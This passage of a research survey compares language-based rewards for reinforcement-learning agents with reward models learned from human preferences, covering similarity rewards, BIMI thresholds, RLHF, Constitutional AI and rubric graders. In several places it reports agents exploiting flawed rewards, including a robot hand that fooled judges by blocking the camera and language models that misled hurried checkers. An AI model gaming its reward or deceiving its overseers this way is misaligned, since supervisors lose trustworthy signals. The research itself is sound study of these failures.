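| Novelty bonus and Rule 3 | 0.15 (50%) | Failed (0%) | Failed (0%) |
| Novelty bonus and a trained reward model | 0.17 (40%) | Failed (0%) | 0.03 (10%) |

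Across the rooms, the success rate was 100% with Rule 1, 73% with Rule 2 and 17% with Rule 3. The trained model, which made real recognition errors, also reached 17%. Partial credit slowed learning significantly in rooms A2 and B3. In A1, the learning scores varied too much to show a significant difference, although half the runs with Rule 2 failed.

With Rule 3, agents in room A2 kept trying to follow the last instruction, to leave through the door on the left. That door is close to the starting point but locked, and agents have to fetch the key first. The novelty bonus was not enough to draw them away.

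Even Rule 1 did not always help. It doubled the learning score in A1, made no difference in B3 and slightly but significantly slowed learning in A2. The forum's instructions for A2 describe a route down a ladder and along a conveyor belt, but agents with only the novelty bonus found a shortcut by jumping. Even a correct reward for following instructions can keep an agent on a worse route than it would have found alone.

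The meaning of Rule 2 is less certain than the table suggests. Huang, Liu and colleagues reprint the same results but describe the reward as a small one for coming within a certain distance of the target. Rule 2 would then measure an error about position rather than the error of satisfying an action condition without the matching state condition. Rule 3 ignores order in both descriptions, so the evidence about order is more secure.

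### What this means for earlier successes

PPO without the novelty bonus never reached the goal in any room. When Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn added Rule 1 in room A2, PPO succeeded in every run, with a learning score of 0.29. PPO with the novelty bonus but no instructions scored 0.63. An ideal language reward therefore let an agent that explored badly reach the goal, but it helped less than the novelty bonus.

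They conclude that earlier studies found benefits from language rewards because the agents used for comparison were weak. This conclusion is most relevant to LEARN, which Goyal and colleagues tested in the same game. Kaplan and colleagues' comparison is also consistent with it, because the agent with a novelty bonus scored highest, though after longer training.

The experiment does not overturn those results. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn trained a new model on descriptions collected for LEARN, but they did not rerun LEARN, and they tested their trained model only in combination with the novelty bonus, as far as they report. LEARN may well speed up an agent that has no other help with exploration. But the experiment does undermine the assumption that the gain requires language. Rewarding novelty also carries a risk, because a robot that tries unfamiliar things can break them. Huang, Lipovetzky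 and Cohn accept that an imperfect language reward may be the better choice where exploration is dangerous.

### Score losses with trained encoders

The 2024 experiments cover more environments and include agents with no extra reward. Huang, Liu and colleagues used two similarity rewards. One, based on PixL2R, compares the instruction with the latest frame, and the other, ELLM-, compares it with a longer stretch of play. They used DEIR as the novelty bonus this time. BIMI is their proposed correction. The score combines success rates on all the subtasks, so an agent cannot do well by mastering only a few. In cells with two numbers, the PixL2R version comes first.

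| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 / 0.150 | 12.4 / 19.4 | 9.4 / 10.8 |
| Similarity and novelty | 0.176 / 0.178 | 17.3 / 30.9 | 10.4 / 11.8 |
| BIMI | 0.162 / 0.156 | 37.5 / 33.6 | 8.0 / 9.4 |
| BIMI and novelty | 0.267 / 0.279 | 57.7 / 56.2 | 11.0 / 13.1 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents given similarity rewards did worse than agents given no extra reward, so a weak comparison agent cannot explain these results. Adding the PixL2R reward to the novelty bonus cut the Minigrid score from 55.5 to 17.3. In Montezuma's Revenge the differences were small, and no agent came close to solving the game within the limit of 8 million frames.

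Besides false positives, missed successes and incomplete instructions could also explain the agents' poor performance. In Minigrid, the models missed many genuine successes, probably because the game's abstract shapes look nothing like CLIP's training images. In Crafter, the fixed instructions for mining a diamond did not cover what to do when a zombie attacks, so the agents might have done badly even with a reward that perfectly measured whether they followed the instructions.

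To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang, Liu and colleagues built two artificial versions of the PixL2R reward. One omitted the reward at a percentage of the correct places. The other rewarded every correct place but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of locations on the map. Agents did worse with the false positives, but a map has far more locations than goals, so the same percentage creates many more false positives than false negatives. The experiment shows that scattered small rewards can seriously harm performance, but not whether one false positive does more harm than one false negative.

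Some false positives may even help, as Bahdanau and colleagues suggested about their discriminator's early errors. But the models here stayed fixed while the agents trained, so nothing corrected the models' mistakes.

A reward model that is accurate on test recordings can still give many false rewards during play, where success is much rarer than in a test set. One of the fine-tuned Crafter models had a reported precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the test pairs it accepted were correct, but its agent still did poorly. If one moment in 1,000 completes the instruction and the model wrongly accepts 1% of the others, about ten of every eleven rewards are false, and the agent learns to seek out the false ones.

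### Stricter thresholds

BIMI, short for binary mutual information, replaces the similarity with a one-time reward:

r = max(1[s ≥ q] − f, 0)

Here s is the model's score for how well the behaviour fits the instruction, and 1[s ≥ q] is 1 if the score reaches the threshold q and 0 otherwise. The program sets q using genuine matches, aiming to accept at least 90% of them. f is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the score for this instruction reached q. If "climb down the ladder" passes the threshold on 40% of steps, the model is probably accepting unrelated behaviour, and the reward falls to 0.6. An instruction that passes on 1% of steps gives a reward of 0.99.

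The published pseudocode sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of scores for genuine matches, which would accept only about the top tenth of them. The reported models recognized about 95–98% of matching test pairs, which fits the written description of the threshold better than the pseudocode.

BIMI roughly tripled the PixL2R reward's score in Minigrid. Adding the BIMI language reward to the novelty bonus clearly improved on the novelty bonus alone in one of three environments, Montezuma's Revenge (0.267 and 0.279 against 0.174). The combination scored about the same as the novelty bonus alone in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter.

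The correction misses some genuine matches, and it penalizes behaviour that an agent has to repeat. A Crafter player must keep drinking water to survive, so the reward for drinking shrinks even when the model correctly detects it. Crafter scores were higher without the frequency term, at 10.7 and 11.1.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MARVL*, set the threshold from ordinary behaviour instead of genuine matches. Their simulated robot arm presses buttons, opens doors and pushes objects. The program records the similarity scores from the first 10,000 steps, before the robot has learned much, and chooses a threshold θ that 97% of them fall below. The reward is then

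r = σ(100(s − θ))

where σ again maps any number to the range 0 to 1. With θ = 0.30, a score of 0.25 earns 0.007, a score of 0.28 earns 0.12 and a score of 0.33 earns 0.95. Small positive scores that any movement would produce almost disappear.

The threshold is set so that about 300 of the first 10,000 steps still exceed it, and most of these are likely to be false positives. Real progress below the threshold receives almost no reward. The gate also does not limit how often the same state can be rewarded. The program adds this reward to the task reward with a weight of 0.05. With γ = 0.99, a misleading state that passes the gate for 100 steps would therefore be worth about 3.2, compared with 1 for a single successful step.

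When Zhou and colleagues removed the gate, the robot took longer to learn to open a door, and its performance at pressing a button collapsed during training. They say BIMI has not effectively solved the problem of false positives, but they did not include it in their comparisons. Their full system requires training CLIP further and providing a goal image for each stage, and they tested it only in simulation.

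A stricter threshold is less of a drawback when attempts are easy to generate. In *VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a video model generates imagined attempts by a real robot arm at tasks such as stacking blocks and erasing a whiteboard. A vision-language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, and the robot learns to imitate the accepted ones. Each attempt gets a single verdict, so the robot cannot accumulate partial credit step by step.

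The judge accepted too many failures when it simply answered yes or no. On 40 attempts that people had labelled, it accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues accept an attempt only if the judge gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, which they found substantially reduced the false positives.

The judge already missed 7 of the 22 successes, and a higher threshold will tend to reject more of them. The system can tolerate this because it generates 500 imagined attempts per kind of task in each round. After two rounds, the robot's average success rate had risen from 46.0% to 86.8%, compared with 75.2% for a robot that imitated only its successful real attempts. Guo and colleagues did not train a robot without the 0.8 threshold, so the threshold's effect on the final success rate is unknown.

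### Rewarding change and fading the reward

Another remedy is to reward increases in similarity instead of its level. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) bases one part of the reward on a potential that measures how closely the current image fits the instruction and a goal image. After each attempt, a vision-language model writes a short diagnosis in a fixed format. A second part of the reward rises when the robot's images move closer to the diagnosis in a shared embedding space, with most weight on the moments that seem to have decided the outcome.

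An agent that waits in a partially matching state receives nothing from the goal part of this reward, apart from a small discounting effect. But the program passes each change in potential through tanh, which compresses large values, and this breaks the cancellation that potential-based shaping relies on. Suppose the potential, in the units passed to tanh, rises by 1 in four equal steps and then falls back in a single step. Ignoring discounting, the agent receives 4 × tanh(0.25) = 0.98 on the way up and loses tanh(1) = 0.76 on the way down. It can therefore still gain reward by repeating the loop, at 0.22 each time.

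Chowdhury and colleagues limit this in two ways. They add the language reward only at steps where the task reward signals failure, and they reduce its weight as the agent improves:

ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

P estimates progress from 0 to 1. It is the larger of a running average of the success rate and the square of the fraction of recent steps on which the goal part of the reward was positive. A successful agent therefore learns mostly from the task reward, although the language reward never disappears completely on failed steps.

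The system had higher average success rates than FuRL, an earlier method that adjusts a vision-language model's embeddings during training. On simulated robot tasks, the averages were 80% against 76% with fixed goals and 70.4% against 64.6% with random goals. On a separate set of tasks, they were 51.7% against 44.2%. The gap for fixed goals comes from two tasks with a 20-point difference each, which could mean one extra successful run out of five on each task. In a smaller test, removing either the change-based rewards or the fading weight made results worse.

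Fading the instruction-based reward removes guidance late in training, when an agent may still be making errors that the instruction could correct. It also requires a separate task reward that reliably signals success, so it doesn't work when the instruction is the only definition of the task.

### Recognition errors and scoring errors

Better encoders should reduce mistakes such as confusing a red pill with a blue one, missing the word "not" or treating a new camera angle as progress. Zhou and colleagues found that CLIP grouped images of their robot by camera position more than by task. After they trained it further on 500 images from several angles, it grouped the images by task. Most of the encoders in these experiments are derived from CLIP, and newer ones may already make fewer of these mistakes.

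Agents failed under Rule 3 because it rewarded them for the last instruction before they had carried out the others. No encoder could have fixed this, since the simulated model had direct access to the game's states and did not have to interpret images or text, yet its agents still succeeded in only 17% of runs.

The results suggest that the harm comes from blending an instruction's conditions into one score before checking them, as with the rope and the badly lit ladder. Raising the threshold on a blended score removes false positives only by also rejecting real successes. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn blame the compression of an instruction into a single number, but Rule 1 in their experiments also produces a single number, and its agents succeeded in every run. A single number is enough if the program checks every condition first and gives the reward only when all of them hold in the right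 order.

One proposal is to score each condition separately. Li and colleagues' reward machines already do something similar. Someone still has to translate the instruction into those conditions correctly. Strict rewards are also rarer, so the agent needs more help with exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, BIMI alone raised the PixL2R score only from 0.142 to 0.162, while BIMI with the novelty bonus raised it to 0.267.

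## Reward models learned from preferences, and how they differ

A program can reward an agent for following an instruction only after the words have been translated into conditions it can check. A supervisor can avoid this step by watching the agent and choosing the better of two attempts. A model fitted to many such choices then supplies the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes this as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games, where it is easiest to compare with written instructions.

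### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, popularized the standard version of the method:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the program records its behaviour.
2. The program picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The person can also call two clips equally good, or impossible to compare, in which case the program discards the pair.
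3. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict a reward for each moment, so that the preferred clips tend to have higher totals.
4. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards.
5. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the person compares clips of that.

Let R_A and R_B be the total predicted rewards for clips A and B. The reward model treats the probability that a person prefers A as

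P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

This is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Müller and Kudenko's scoring network also used. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other. If three of four judges prefer A, the best-fitting probability that A is preferred is 0.75. Then exp(R_A) is three times exp(R_B), so the total R_A exceeds the total R_B by ln 3, or about 1.10. If the judges split evenly, the totals are equal. Training minimizes the same cross-entropy loss as in supervised grounding, with the judge's choice as the label.

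The comparisons determine only the difference between the two total rewards, so adding 5 to both totals would fit the comparisons equally well. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero. They also made all runs the same length, as Rocamonde and colleagues later did in CartPole, so that the end of a run could not reveal the task.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better, so the model treats 10% of answers as random. Three votes out of four then imply a reward gap of ln 3.5, or about 1.25. The allowance matters more for obvious pairs, because it limits the loss from any single answer to about 3. Without it, a wrong answer on a pair with a gap of 10 would add about 10 to the loss, and training would distort the model's other predictions to reduce that.

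### Results with human judges

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task, then took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, training with a reward learned from 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Human choices ranged from half as efficient as choices computed from the true reward to equally efficient, though each human result comes from a single training run.

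Human choices worked better than computed ones on one task, which used a four-legged robot called Ant. Christiano and colleagues had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guidance proved useful.

Atari games were harder, and agents trained with 5,500 human comparisons per game improved on most of the seven games but often did worse than agents trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a racing game, people favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the agent did better than one trained on the score with the same kind of algorithm.

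In one persuasive demonstration of the method, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips repeatedly, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and the resulting backflip was much less elegant. That judgment was the researchers' own, and this is only one trick, but it illustrates a common situation in which people can recognize good behavior but would struggle to write down what makes it good.

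People have to keep comparing clips during training. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the beginning, the reward model for Pong learned only part of the game from those early clips. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to score consistently. In a separate test with simulated robots, a reward model trained on comparisons computed from the true rewards worked much better than one trained on the reward totals themselves, probably because the totals varied so widely. On Atari, neither kind of label was consistently better.

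### The case for reward modelling

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this approach into a broader research programme. They propose learning what the user wants separately from learning how to achieve it. They assume that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough from feedback and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

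If the second assumption holds, a supervisor can train an agent to do things the supervisor cannot do. For example, someone who can't steer a robot through a backflip can still judge whether it did one well. The judge doesn't need to know which movements caused a good landing, because the learning algorithm determines that. The judge also doesn't have to watch all of the training. The backflipping robot practised for about 70 simulated hours, and people watched far less than that.

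The assumption that judging a result is easier than producing it fails for some tasks. Judging a yes-or-no answer is about as hard as answering the question, although Leike and colleagues argue that judging becomes easier if the answer comes with an explanation. For work that is too long or technical for one person to judge, they suggest that previously trained agents could help. For example, the agents could give a person judging a novel a summary of the plot and a report on the grammar. Leike and colleagues leave open whether the agents' errors would accumulate.

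Leike and colleagues warn that an agent may find behaviour the reward model overrates, and they call problems of this sort possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling. They reproduce a 2018 Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed, an example of over-optimization. Continued feedback helps because a judge who sees the exploit can mark it down.

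### Where the boundary lies

The term "reward model" covers both these methods and the earlier ones. Rocamonde and colleagues use it for CLIP's similarity scores, which they did not fit to anyone's judgments of the task. Bahdanau and colleagues use it for a network trained on instructions and finished arrangements of blocks, without any comparisons.

It is more useful to compare methods by whether the supervisor makes a statement before the agent acts or judges its behaviour afterwards. A program can misread a statement, or the statement can leave something out. When the supervisor judges behaviour, they can misperceive it, or the reward model can learn the wrong thing from the judgment.

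By this test, some systems that learn their rewards from comparisons still count as instruction-based. Müller and Kudenko fitted their network to comparisons, but a vision-language model made those comparisons from a written goal. The supervisor supplied only that goal, so the system had to interpret an instruction and could misinterpret it.

The contractors in Christiano and colleagues' experiments also read a written task description before they compared pairs of clips. The difference is that a person judged which clip in each pair better matched the description, and could also penalize a clumsy movement that the description didn't mention.

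### What each message tells the learner

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe many kinds of feedback with one formula. They treat feedback as a choice c from a set of options, made by someone who tends to choose options with higher reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

The sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. With two clips as the options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. With an instruction, the options are all the things the person could have said. A sentence has no reward of its own, so the program must first identify the behaviours that satisfy it and average their rewards. An error in this grounding step makes the learner draw the wrong conclusion from a sensible instruction.

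One example is a robot crossing a room with a rug. A person compares a path over the rug with a path around it, and chooses the path around. This choice rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug, which is about half of the possibilities. The robot learns nothing about the destination, because both paths end at the same place. It learns more from a demonstration of the same path, because the person could have shown any path, including one that stopped short.

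A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among 25 sentences carries up to log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits. In practice people can choose from far more than 25 sentences. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons, while the instruction "do a backflip" is three words. But those words are enough only for a program that can already represent fairly well what a backflip looks like, whereas the reward model learned this from the comparisons alone.

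### Instructions and descriptions of value

A supervisor can also write about what is valuable instead of what to do. For example, "Falls damage the robot" describes something the supervisor cares about, and it would still be useful in a building with no ladder, unlike the instruction "Use the ladder."

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) used a mushroom-picking game in *How to talk so AI will learn* to work out when each is more helpful. The game has nine mushrooms, one for each combination of three colours and three patterns. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value, blue subtracts 2, and red makes no difference. Spots add 1, stripes subtract 1, and a solid pattern makes no difference. A tourist visits patches of three different mushrooms and picks one in each. A guide who knows the values can see the first patch and sends the tourist a single message.

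Their model of the guide depends on the *horizon* H, the number of patches the tourist will visit. The value of a message is

U = (1/H) × U_present + (1 − 1/H) × U_future

where U_present is the average reward the message leads to in the visible patch, and U_future is the average over all possible patches.

Suppose the visible patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2), and a tourist picks at random when the guide's message doesn't apply to a patch. The guide can give the instruction "pick the spotted red one" or the description "green is worth 2". The instruction is worth 1 in this patch but averages 0.25 in future ones, because the spotted red mushroom appears in only a third of them. The description doesn't help in this patch, which has no green mushrooms, so the tourist picks at random and averages −0.67. In future patches, the description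 averages 1.29.

| Patches visited | Value of the instruction | Value of the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

The instruction is better for a tourist under close supervision, and the description is better for one who will soon be alone.

To test whether people behave this way, Sumers and colleagues had 99 participants each advise 28 tourists, producing 2,772 messages. Participants chose from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, and the tourists visited one, two or four patches. Of the participants, 96 used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when the tourist would visit more.

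The researchers then compared ways of interpreting the messages. A literal learner uses only what the message states. A pragmatic learner asks which values would have led a helpful guide to choose that message. For example, if the guide points to the spotted red mushroom, the pragmatic learner infers that its features are probably better than those of the other two mushrooms. The last column shows how much reward the learner loses, compared with always making the best choice, as it then picks 25 mushrooms and learns from the results.

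| Learner | Average reward in future patches | Reward lost over 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |
| Pragmatic, told the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |

Perfect choices would average 1.75, so one message reduced the loss by 16% when read literally and by up to 22% when read pragmatically. The pragmatic gains came mainly from instructions, which contain less general information when taken literally. Similarity matching and most supervised grounding work like the literal learner, since they reward whatever fits the words without accounting for why the supervisor chose them.

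The learner in the experiment knew exactly what every message meant, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the methods in earlier sections, interpreting the language. It also used fixed menus and one-step choices. It is good evidence about which kind of message to send, but it does not measure how often a program would misread real sentences about a real environment.

### Combining language with demonstrations

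A vague instruction becomes clearer when paired with a demonstration. In *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. A supervisor guides the arm along a path and adds a comment such as "Stay away", which doesn't name an object. The path alone is also ambiguous, because a curve around the laptop may bring the mug closer to the person, and the supervisor might have wanted either effect.

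A language model compares the supervisor's path with the shortest path between the same two points and rewrites the comment, for example as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene matter for this instruction, in this case the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop.

The reward model learns from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a reward that would make the supervisor's path a good choice. An added penalty discourages it from using irrelevant numbers:

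penalty = Σ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s with number j changed) − r(s)|

Here mⱼ is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. If moving the table changes the reward for staying away from the laptop, the penalty rises. Deleting the irrelevant numbers is simpler but did poorly when the language model marked some numbers wrongly, because the reward model could not recover a deleted number it needed.

In simulation, a reward model that received the instruction without these markings needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. The language model recovered the intended wish from a vague comment 76.4% of the time, in a test with only six possible wishes: to stay close to or away from the table, the laptop or the person. Clear comments still worked better than rewritten vague ones. Of the numbers the language model marked as relevant, 53% were correct with vague comments, 71% after rewriting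 and 79% when the supervisor had been clear from the start.

Hwang and colleagues also used 1,200 demonstrations that two experts gave on a real robot. When the reward model was used to choose among recorded paths, the lost reward was 44.8% lower than without the markings. Choosing among recorded paths is an easier test than training an agent on the reward, because an agent could search for paths that the model overrates. The experiments did not include such an agent.

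### When the judges are wrong

In one of OpenAI's experiments, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. It learned to stop between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp on video. The human judges approved, and the reward model correctly learned what they approved of. More comparisons from the same camera would have strengthened the mistake. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth.

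An instruction might not have prevented this. A program that compares "grasp the ball" with the same camera image could also mistake a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it. However, a program with access to the simulator could check whether the fingers were touching the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest a different remedy. If the learning algorithm had a model of the judge's belief that the hand was holding the ball, it could attribute the approval to holding the ball rather than to blocking the camera. They prove conditions under which this would recover what the judge values. Their work is theoretical, and the method requires a sufficiently good model of what the judge believes. They also cite a 2024 study in which the same problem arose with language models, which misled people who had limited time to check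 answers and programs.

Even careful judges can give a misleading signal, because a comparison records which option is better but not by how much. In an example from Casper and colleagues, option A is always worth 1 to the judge. Option B is worth 10, but the judge notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise rates it at 0. The judge therefore prefers A in 60% of comparisons. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives A a higher reward than B by ln 1.5, or about 0.41, even though the judge's ratings average 4 for B and 1 for A.

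Judges also disagree. Casper and colleagues cite three language-model projects in which pairs of judges, or judges and researchers, agreed 63% to 77% of the time. A single reward model is usually trained as if this disagreement were noise, so it favors the majority's preferences. They also cite a 2022 study in which people checking summaries written by a language model missed more than half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

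### Comparing the methods

| | Written instruction | Preference comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for a new wish | None, if a program can already ground the words | From a handful to thousands |
| Wishes that are hard to put into words | Poor | Good, if the judge recognizes success |
| Ambiguity | The words may be vague, or the program may misread them | The judge's reason is unknown |
| Correcting a mistake | Rewrite the text, or repair the grounding | Compare clips that include the mistake |
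| New tasks | Write a new sentence | Usually collect new comparisons |

The number of comparisons a reward model needs depends mostly on how much it has to learn. In *CRED* (2026), 25 participants each made only six comparisons per robot task. If each comparison ruled out half of the remaining reward functions, six would leave 1 in 64. A network that starts from raw data needs far more comparisons. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), such a network learned each user's taste in robot movements from ten ranking tasks and reached an accuracy of 0.57, compared with 0.97 for a reward model that used features learned beforehand from human-generated data. The gap was much smaller for images and sounds.

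Each comparison also takes more viewing than a rating because a person has to assess two pieces of behaviour, as *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out. Still, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari comparisons took only about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Supervised grounding can need many more labels, but it spreads their cost over many instructions.

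Comparisons have a clear advantage when a goal is hard to put into words. The hand-written reward formula for the backflip combined rotation, height and speed, but it still missed what made the motion look good. A short instruction to a similarity model would miss it too, unless the encoder had learned to tell a graceful flip from a clumsy one. The advantage depends on the judge being able to see what matters, and the people judging the robot hand could not.

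A chosen clip shows which behaviour the judge preferred, but not why. If the better clip has the mug far from both the laptop and the person, either distance could be the reason. More comparisons or an explanation in words can show which one mattered. In the user study of *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), each participant made comparisons under four conditions. In some of them, each set of ten comparisons came after an explanation of which feature the robot's information left unclear, such as the laptop.

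When a judge sees the agent exploiting a learned reward model, they can correct it by preferring other behavior in later comparisons, without explaining what went wrong. If the reward comes from an instruction, the supervisor first has to find out whether the instruction was badly worded or the program misread it. For example, rewording "climb down the ladder" won't help if the program mistakes a window for the ladder.

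Instructions have an advantage over comparisons when a mistake must never happen even once. Comparisons normally rank what the agent has already done, so a judge can't mark down a robot for spilling hot coffee on someone until it has done so, at least in simulation. An instruction can forbid it in advance. Leike and colleagues suggest natural language for this purpose because realistic clips of disasters that have not happened may be hard to generate. Sumers and colleagues make the same point about poisonous mushrooms. The instruction still needs a program that can recognize the forbidden outcome, and prohibitions were among the instructions that similarity matching handled worst.

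The same limit affects exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge, a judge can't prefer a clip of the agent picking up the key until the agent has reached it, but an instruction can refer to the key from the start.

A reward model trained on comparisons of backflips has no input for specifying a different task, such as cartwheels. The supervisor would have to compare clips again, although some of what the network learned about the robot might carry over. If the model takes instructions as input, the supervisor can give it a new one immediately. ReWiND's results on unfamiliar robot tasks suggest that this can work when the new tasks resemble the old ones.

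A reward model learned from preferences can fail when it is reused, even for the same task. Casper and colleagues cite work in which learned reward models failed to train new agents from scratch, although the original agents had learned from them. The original agents' behaviour had shaped the comparisons, so the models were most accurate for the situations those agents had reached, but new agents start out making different mistakes.

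## Reward models that read instructions

A language model can serve as a reward model that takes instructions as input. It scores an answer to a request against a written criterion, such as "prefer short answers", and the supervisor can change the score by rewriting the criterion. A model used this way is an instruction-reading reward model, or *grader* for short.

Researchers have developed graders mainly to train other language models. There, the agent's behaviour is the answer it writes, and it usually receives one reward for the whole answer. The written criteria often form a *rubric*, a list of yes-or-no conditions with weights. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine them like this:

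R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|

Here gₖ is 1 if the grader marks criterion k as met and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers desirable properties, with positive weights wₖ, and the second covers undesirable ones, with negative weights.

Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine gives weight 3 to stating the correct dose, 2 to explaining when to see a doctor and −1 to running over 200 words. A short answer that states only the dose earns (3 + 1)/6, or 0.67, because it gets credit for staying within the word limit. A long answer that covers both points but exceeds the limit earns 5/6, or 0.83. If the supervisor changes the last weight to −4, the short answer earns 0.78 and the long one 0.56, so training now favours the short one.

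### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced AI feedback from written principles in *Constitutional AI*. They trained an assistant at Anthropic to avoid harm using about ten principles and no human labels of harmful answers, though people still compared answers for helpfulness. They first had a language model criticize and rewrite its own answers, then trained it on the rewrites. This model then produced pairs of answers, and a language model picked the answer in each pair that better fitted a principle. They trained a reward model on these choices.

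One aim was to let developers change the objective without collecting new human labels. But the reward model received only conversations, not the principles, so a developer who edited a principle would have to generate new comparisons and retrain the reward model.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, kept the criteria as part of the reward. They turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2026 into 329 separately scored items. In their experiments they used 89 of these, fitted the items' weights to rankings made by language models, and then changed some of the weights by hand. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved three models' answers to the political right, even on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made answers more helpful but also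 more harmful.

Reinforcement learning can cause problems when models find answers that the grader overrates. The models in this experiment had little opportunity to search for such answers because they learned by imitating the highest-scoring answers from a fixed pool.

### RewardAnything

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, trained one reward model to apply whatever principle appears in its input. The model receives a principle, a prompt and several answers. It writes out its reasoning, scores each answer and ranks them all. Handling the answers together takes less computation than comparing them in pairs, which can require 45 comparisons for ten answers.

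Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers, and set aside 50 for testing. Language models scored and ranked answers under each of the other 150, and a program extracted the rankings that most of the models agreed on. This produced about 4,000 training examples without human labels.

They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Here each output was an evaluation, which scored well if it came close to the agreed ranking. Swapping a good answer with a bad one lowered the score more than swapping two of similar quality.

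The benchmark, RABench, contains 1,002 rankings under the 50 unfamiliar principles. Language models produced these rankings too, but two people checked each one, and Yu and colleagues kept only those that both accepted.

| Model | Pairs of answers in the right order |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.5% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.8% |
| Best of three conventional reward models | 71.4% |
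| Qwen3-8B before training | 71.3% |

A small model therefore learned to apply new principles about as well as much larger ones. Reinforcement learning was essential, because when the model only imitated the agreed evaluations, its accuracy fell to 62.3%, below where it started. However, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four models that produced the benchmark's rankings, and RewardAnything learned from rankings made in a similar way. The benchmark scores may therefore partly reflect agreement with these models' habits rather than with human readings of the principles.

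Another test changed only the text of the principle. It used the hard section of RM-Bench, an existing benchmark, which pairs a correct but brief answer with a wrong but detailed one. RewardAnything chose the correct answer 82.5% of the time when the principle was to judge only correctness, and 81.6% when length served as a tie-breaker. It did notably worse when the principle gave length and correctness equal importance. Yu and colleagues attribute this to unclear priorities, but that principle also ranked short answers as the worst, so a model that followed it would lose accuracy on this test. When a principle contained several aims, listing them could work less well than the vague "Good responses are preferred", and rules for settling conflicts between them worked best.

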